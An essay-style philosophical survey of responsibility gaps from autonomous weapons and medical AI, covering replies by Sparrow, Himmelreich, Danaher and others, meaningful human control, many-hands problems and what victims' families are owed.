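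Premise 2 has exceptions. For example, negligent designers are still responsible. Sparrow also accepts that a commander is responsible for weapons that sometimes miss, such as long-range artillery. The argument concerns weapons that really choose their targets, which Sparrow compares to child soldiers. A child can choose whom to shoot, so the adult who gave the order does not fully control the result, but the child is too young to be held responsible.

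The weakest part of Sparrow's argument is the claim that a machine's choices can release the commander from responsibility before the machine can bear any. A guard dog also acts on its own desires, yet most people would blame an owner who let it loose in a playground. Sparrow needs to show that an autonomous weapon differs from the dog in some way that matters, and unpredictability alone is not enough.

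Sparrow expected human approval to avoid the problem until faster combat made such approval impractical. But he added that a version of the problem arises even when a human has the final say. His example is a pilot who decides whether to fire by looking at icons that a program has drawn from radar data. Patriot crews had relied on a similar display in 2003.

### Answering for a known risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, denies premise 3 of both arguments, that the people involved lack the necessary control. Suppose a commander orders an autonomous weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The commander doesn't control whether it bombs a particular group of soldiers, but does control whether there is any risk of a bombing, because without the order there would be none.

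Himmelreich compares this to a killer who uses a machine that kills one of two people at random. The killer doesn't control which one dies, but that is no excuse. A commander usually has better intentions, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The climber and a ranger die. If the risk was reasonable, the leader isn't to blame but must still answer for taking it.

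Matthias had rejected this kind of reply in a footnote, arguing that statistics on how often lifts work well don't rule out errors and so don't settle who is responsible. Himmelreich's reply is more convincing. Surgeons can't predict which patient will die during surgery, but they can be expected to explain why an operation was worth the risk. The medical director could explain in the same way why the ward used a program known to be wrong in, say, one case in 500.

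The reply has a cost, which Himmelreich accepts. These three claims cannot all be true:

- The commander does not control whether the weapon bombs these particular soldiers.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for the bombing of these particular soldiers.

On Himmelreich's view, the commander is responsible for taking a risk and not, strictly speaking, for any deaths that result. If two hospitals run the same program with the same care and a patient dies in only one of them, their directors would also be equally responsible. Many people would find it hard to tell the dead patient's family that.

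It also does little to address the knowledge condition. The medical director knew the program would sometimes be wrong, but not that buying monitors would make it wrong far more often. Himmelreich's reply works well for the risk the director accepted, but much less well for the additional risk nobody knew about.

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer also argue that there is a basis for holding people responsible when they knowingly use an unpredictable machine, because everyday ideas of accountability already cover them.

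### Directing the machine and adapting the practice

Sven Nyholm argues that the machine acts together with a person, not alone. He holds that the person who supervises the machine and can stop it is responsible, much as a manager is for a team. This also challenges premise 3 in both arguments. Himmelreich notes that Nyholm admits he has not worked out a full theory. The idea fits the medical director, who decided what the program was for and could withdraw it. It fits the doctor less well, because people who supervise a machine in name only may direct very little of what it does.

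In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard challenges Matthias's assumption that traditional ideas of responsibility are too rigid to cope with new kinds of machine, describing responsibility instead as a flexible practice that can adapt to them. For instance, people can respond to a harmful machine by correcting it and demanding that its makers improve it. But the practice can also adapt unfairly, as when an operator becomes a moral crumple zone. And although retraining the intensive-care program would protect the next patient, it would not settle whether anyone wronged the patient who died.

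The recent paper *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends blaming the AI system itself, which challenges premise 4 of Sparrow's argument. Sparrow thinks of responsibility mainly in terms of punishment, but blame can also mean judging that an action reflects badly on whoever did it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) is more practical, proposing ways to hold either the AI or an associated entity, such as its owner, accountable when an agent could cause significant harm. This could help if an agent keeps running after its owner has disappeared. But if programs can be blamed, a hospital could use one as a scapegoat.

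*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a mirage. It argues that a system either has the capacity to be governed by norms or lacks it, and that present optimising systems lack it. The machine therefore can't take any share of responsibility away from people. Designers answer for the system's structure, deployers for the setting in which they use it, and operators for checking its output.

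The argument explains why nobody should assign 40% of the blame to a program, but it doesn't refute Matthias, who wrote that the gap concerns the human side of the relationship. Ruling out blame for the machine doesn't give the engineer or the doctor any more control. The argument also assumes that operators can do the checking expected of them. Filler is more worried that commanders who could still exercise judgement will use machines as a pretext for giving it up. A commander who does this and then claims there is a gap is making an excuse.

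### Taking responsibility without fault

Other philosophers accept that nobody had enough control but reject premise 1 of Matthias's argument, that responsibility always requires control. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This is also a reply to Sparrow's claim that there is nobody else to hold responsible.

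Consent makes the arrangement fairer than blaming whichever officer was on duty. But a general who signs such an agreement doesn't become guilty of what the weapon later does, just as a father who pays his son's fine hasn't committed the offence. The agreement could create a duty to explain, apologise or resign. An organisation could also be tempted to choose someone expendable, which is why Champagne and Tonkens's condition about standing matters.

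Trystan Goetze proposes that designers should take responsibility for what their systems do, even if they haven't signed anything, because they are so closely connected with it. Parents do the same when a young child breaks a neighbour's window. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes this as vicarious responsibility through moral entanglement. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* argues more broadly that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their parent companies should each take on responsibility in particular ways.

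In the 2024 article *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener goes further and argues that people in such cases already have a responsibility, whether or not they take it on. On this view, you must answer for a harm if you caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if you did everything the duty required. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It doesn't imply blame, because your answer may show that you took every reasonable precaution.

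### Gaps that may be welcome

The philosopher John Danaher accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps but thinks some of them are good. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he starts from choices in which every option brings a serious moral loss. Suppose two patients need the last bed in intensive care. A doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years about a death that nobody could have prevented without causing another. If a machine chose by a rule the hospital had carefully considered, nobody would have to bear that guilt.

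This doesn't deny any premise of Matthias's argument, only that its conclusion must be bad news. It conflicts with premise 1 of Sparrow's argument if the same reasoning extends to war. Danaher's case is strongest when the options are about equally bad and people have already debated the rule in public. It doesn't cover the patient with the portable monitor, because moving that patient was a mistake, not a tragic choice. Relief from guilt, which Cummings feared a moral buffer would provide, can also be dangerous in practice because doctors who feel it may stop checking for mistakes.

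Peter Königs has argued that responsibility gaps need not be a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a gap by definition means that something is missing, so it makes no sense to acknowledge one and remain indifferent. This objection is mostly about the word "gap", since someone who agrees with Königs could say instead that there are harms for which nobody is responsible.

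### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to prevent responsibility gaps through design. They build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to help an injured person in the street but be unable to go outside. Blaming them for not helping would be unfair, because the process behind their behaviour doesn't respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this process to include the machines people act through, and set two conditions.

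The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if those facts had been different. In one example, a program seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, because most of its wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

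The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink.

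In the intensive-care case, the relevant reason for moving patients is that they are well enough. The program alone fails the tracking condition because it would have recommended the move even if this patient had been sicker, as long as the portable monitor was there. But the system also includes the doctor, who would have refused if the chart had shown a sudden drop in blood pressure. Together, the doctor and the program respond to obvious danger but not to the subtler signs that the hospital bought the program to detect.

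Tracing fails too if the engineer and the doctor each meet only half of the condition. Suppose the engineer knows that such programs can mistake features of the care for features of the patient, but thinks moving patients is the doctors' business. The doctor knows that the family will expect an explanation, but believes that the program judges only how ill people are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern in an army, where the programmers know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while the commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon. They conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

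The hospital could have prevented this gap by teaching the doctors about that type of error, or by making the engineer's team responsible for checking the program after any change of equipment. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, people who use a system should check beforehand whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must make that check possible. If hospitals commonly take these precautions, the medical director was negligent after all, and the case looks less like a gap and more like an earlier mistake by someone who was not on the ward that night.

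### Objections to the two conditions

One difficulty with tracking is deciding whose reasons count. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that tracking could mean responding to the reasons that actually motivate people or to the reasons that ought to guide them. The difference shows in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own example of a commander who gains an advantage by deliberately using a weapon that can't comply with the law of war. They say the weapon satisfies tracking because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. This correctly identifies the commander as responsible for the attack, but it also means a system can pass the test while doing something terrible. They accept this because they regard meaningful human control as necessary for good behaviour but not sufficient.

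How well the system must respond is also unclear. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave the threshold to be set for each purpose, and suggest that a robot in healthcare should be more responsive to distress than one in a shop. A hospital will need some other standard to decide whether missing one deteriorating patient in 200 is acceptable.

Himmelreich's alternative requires only that a certain outcome, such as a risk of harm, reliably follows when someone gives an order and doesn't occur otherwise. The machine doesn't have to respond to moral reasons, as it does under tracking, but the commander needs more control. This condition is easier to test, but a very crude weapon could meet it. Tracking is therefore more useful for deciding whether to deploy a system, while Himmelreich's condition is more useful for finding someone who must explain the decision to deploy it.

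The tracing condition may also be too easy to satisfy, because one person is enough. If an engineer fully understood the program and accepted responsibility for it, every hospital that used it would meet the condition, even if none of the doctors understood what their screens showed. The engineer could explain a death afterwards but could hardly prevent it. A hospital should therefore ask for someone who meets the condition and can also intervene.

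### Many hands

In a true responsibility gap, nobody meets the conditions for blame. In a problem of many hands, several people are at fault, but each fault is small and none seems bad enough to match the result. The intensive-care case would fit this second pattern if the engineer had skipped a routine test, the purchasing manager had ignored a request to report new equipment, and the doctor had only skimmed the chart. Each would deserve some of the blame, but nobody would deserve all of it. The Therac-25 overdoses are closer to this pattern than to a true gap.

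A case can also look like a responsibility gap because nobody knows who did what. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* separates uncertainty about who caused a harm from doubt about whether that person acted knowingly. Better records can resolve the uncertainty, but they can't make an engineer responsible for something no engineer could have foreseen. An investigator should therefore list each person's lapses before concluding that there is a gap. That conclusion is premature if the list is empty only because the logs are missing.

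Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, argues that adding people to a case doesn't reduce anyone's duty to answer for what happened. In one of his examples, a car's software speeds up when it mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Both the designer and the owner must answer for the whole crash, though the one who contributed more may have a stronger duty to do so. Kiener therefore thinks AI produces too much responsibility to handle easily, rather than too little.

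When several people contribute to a harm, it is plausible that each must answer fully for their part, but less plausible that each deserves full blame. Ten people can each explain their own part in a death, but blaming each of them as if they had caused it alone would be excessive. If each person's lapse was minor, each deserves minor blame, and the total may never match the harm. It doesn't have to, because blame depends on what people did and knew, and a small lapse can have terrible results through bad luck.

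Groups can also decide something that none of their members wanted. Suppose a committee of three will adopt the intensive-care program only if it is accurate, staff can check it, and it works with the hospital's records. The committee votes on each requirement separately, and each member doubts that the program meets a different one. Each requirement passes by two votes to one, so the committee adopts a program that every member would have rejected.

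Nobody on this committee chose the result, though members are responsible for separate findings that led to it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that a procedure for decisions of this kind can avoid both responsibility gaps and "fragmentation" only if one person determines the decision. Fragmentation means that different people are responsible for different parts of a result. A hospital can make one person answerable by letting the medical director decide, but then it loses the protection of a real vote. It could instead keep the committee and require a final vote on the whole proposal, which would have stopped the adoption here.

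Software agents may make the problem worse. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that many agents interacting to produce a result create their own many-hands problem. If one agent gathers patient data, another summarises it and a third recommends the wrong move, a doctor who approves the recommendation may not know which agent made the mistake, let alone who configured it.

### What people owe the victim besides money

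Even if an insurer pays the patient's family in full and nobody deserves punishment, the family may still be owed an explanation. Sparrow argues that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know why those people died, including who was responsible and what their reasons were. A payment from an anonymous fund would not provide that information.

Kiener gives the fullest account of what the family can ask for, using an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous to treat the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason someone fails to act on becomes a reason to do the next best thing. The driver had a reason to avoid hitting anyone. He can't undo the accident, but he can acknowledge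 his part in it, explain what happened and assure the parents that he took care.

Another philosopher, David Shoemaker, does not think this is a form of moral responsibility. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's. On that view, a driver who explains himself to the parents is being decent but is not answering for anything. Both sides can agree that the driver should speak to the parents, so the disagreement matters less to the parents than to philosophers.

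In the intensive-care case, the doctor could tell the family what the chart showed and why the move seemed safe. The medical director could explain why the ward relied on the program, and the company could explain how the monitors gave the program misleading data. Saying only that "the computer recommended it" would be true but inadequate, because it leaves out every human decision. Four separate letters, with each author denying any wrongdoing, might be nearly as hurtful. The hospital should therefore name one person to give the family a complete account, without letting that person take the blame for everyone else.

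The family can also reasonably expect the hospital to act on what it has learned. Once the hospital knows that the monitors give the program misleading readings, it can turn the program off or correct it. If it does neither and another patient dies in the same way, the people who chose to keep using the program will have had the knowledge and control that blame requires.
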